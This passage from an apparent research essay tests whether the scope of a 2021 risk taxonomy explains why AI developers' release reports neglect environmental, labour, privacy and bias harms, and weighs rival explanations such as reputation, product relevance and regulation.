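The interviews can suggest possible motives but can't show how common each one is. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and those people's contacts, and seven of the ten worked in the United States. The interview guide also suggested some of the answers by listing time, legal risk, harm to reputation and lack of resources as examples of barriers to reporting. It had no question about whether a published taxonomy had influenced what the developer examined. None of the quoted interviewees blames a scope statement, but they might not have thought of it or noticed that the checklist they used had left anything out.

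### Testing the scope explanation

If scope statements cause neglect, developers should report harms inside the usual scope more often than harms outside it, and the gap should widen as the taxonomies spread. The yearly averages partly support this. Between 2022 and 2025, the environmental score fell by 86% and the labour score by 82%. Bias fell by 39% and sensitive content by 28%, while privacy rose slightly from a very low base.

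But the decline in bias reporting needs another explanation, because the 2021 taxonomy covers bias. The decline was not steady, as the average score for bias reporting recovered from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third. Scope is an even weaker explanation for the gap in privacy reporting. The taxonomy devotes a whole risk area to private information, yet 83% of release reports scored zero on privacy.

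*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with 26 sets of guidelines on AI ethics and found similar gaps. All ten cards discussed the quality of the model's data, training or results, but none explained how the developer protected the privacy of the people in the data. The cards also neglected fairness and users' autonomy, which concern how a model behaves in use. The sample is small, but it again shows that developers omit much that an assessment limited to the model's operation would include.

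Leaving training-phase harms out of scope didn't prevent reporting either. Developers' average environmental score rose from 1.43 in 2021, when the taxonomy came out, to 1.71 in 2022, though only seven reports date from 2021. DeepMind reported emissions from training Gopher in its own 2022 taxonomy paper. The average then dropped to 0.58 in 2023. A lack of methods can't explain the drop, since developers evidently could report such figures. The taxonomy may have had a delayed effect, but competition between developers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 is at least as plausible a cause.

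The records of individual companies count more heavily against the scope explanation. Google shares the highest average for labour with Cohere, and its reports earned about 10 of the 23 points awarded to all developers in that category. Google's own laboratory wrote the exclusion, so one would expect the effect to be strongest there. Meta reported its training emissions more fully than almost any other developer but scored zero on labour. The 2021 scope statement excluded both harms, so a rule against assessing training can't explain why Meta reported one and not the other.

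Scope may still have had some influence. A small developer that copies a checklist is more likely to repeat its omissions than Google or Meta, which have staff who know the wider literature. The averages can't show how often this happened.

### Rival explanations

A lack of methods is a more plausible explanation for the gap in labour reporting than for any other gap in the table. Labour's average was low even in 2022, and there is no accepted test for the psychological effects of annotation. Reuel and colleagues think methods are also lacking for privacy, but their dataset contains 162 outside results on privacy, so at least some methods exist. A lack of methods doesn't fully excuse the silence on labour either, because developers don't need new methods to publish the lowest hourly rate in their contracts or the limit on how long annotators may view violent material.

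Concern for reputation fits the decline in environmental reporting well. A developer can present a low rate of toxic answers as an achievement, whereas an emissions figure mostly attracts criticism and tends to grow with the model. But this explanation is too flexible, since it can account for both reporting toxicity and not reporting energy use. It also doesn't easily explain why Meta published training emissions for several models even though larger models made the figures look worse.

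Product relevance explains much the same pattern without assuming that companies have anything to hide. Model cards help people choose and use a model, and a business building a customer-service chatbot wants to know whether it will insult users. The wages of the people who trained the model don't affect how it performs. On this account, developers neglect labour because few customers ask about it. The explanation fits privacy less well, since customers ought to care a great deal about it.

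Regulation could override all of these motives, but only for the subjects it covers. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than the others. Most of the difference came from disclosures about how their models are used, such as usage policies, and little came from data, labour or computing. Regulation can also move information out of public view. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly concern disclosure "behind closed doors". The EU code's form for training energy is one example, so a developer may have already calculated a figure that its system card omits.

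If developers mainly report what the law requires, the scope of risk assessments could affect reporting indirectly. Officials who write reporting rules also work from lists of risks, and when they leave out annotators, as in the EU's documentation rules, companies don't have to report on annotator labour.

The counts don't show which of these explanations is right for labour, because under any of them developers would report little. Annotation is outside the usual scope, partly hard to measure, embarrassing, of little interest to customers and subject to almost no disclosure rules. Energy is more informative because it is easy to measure and developers once reported it. Reputation, product relevance and the lack of a public reporting duty are therefore more likely causes of the decline in reporting. But the environmental category combines training with operation, so the scores don't show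 which phase developers stopped reporting.

Researchers could test the effect of scope more directly with the dataset that Reuel and colleagues published. They could mark which release reports cite the DeepMind taxonomy and check whether those reports score lower on labour and training energy than other reports from around the same year by developers of similar size and type. The test would work better for energy, because only 15 reports mention labour. A new law requiring public reporting of annotators' pay would be a stronger test, because it would change the duty to report without changing the taxonomies.
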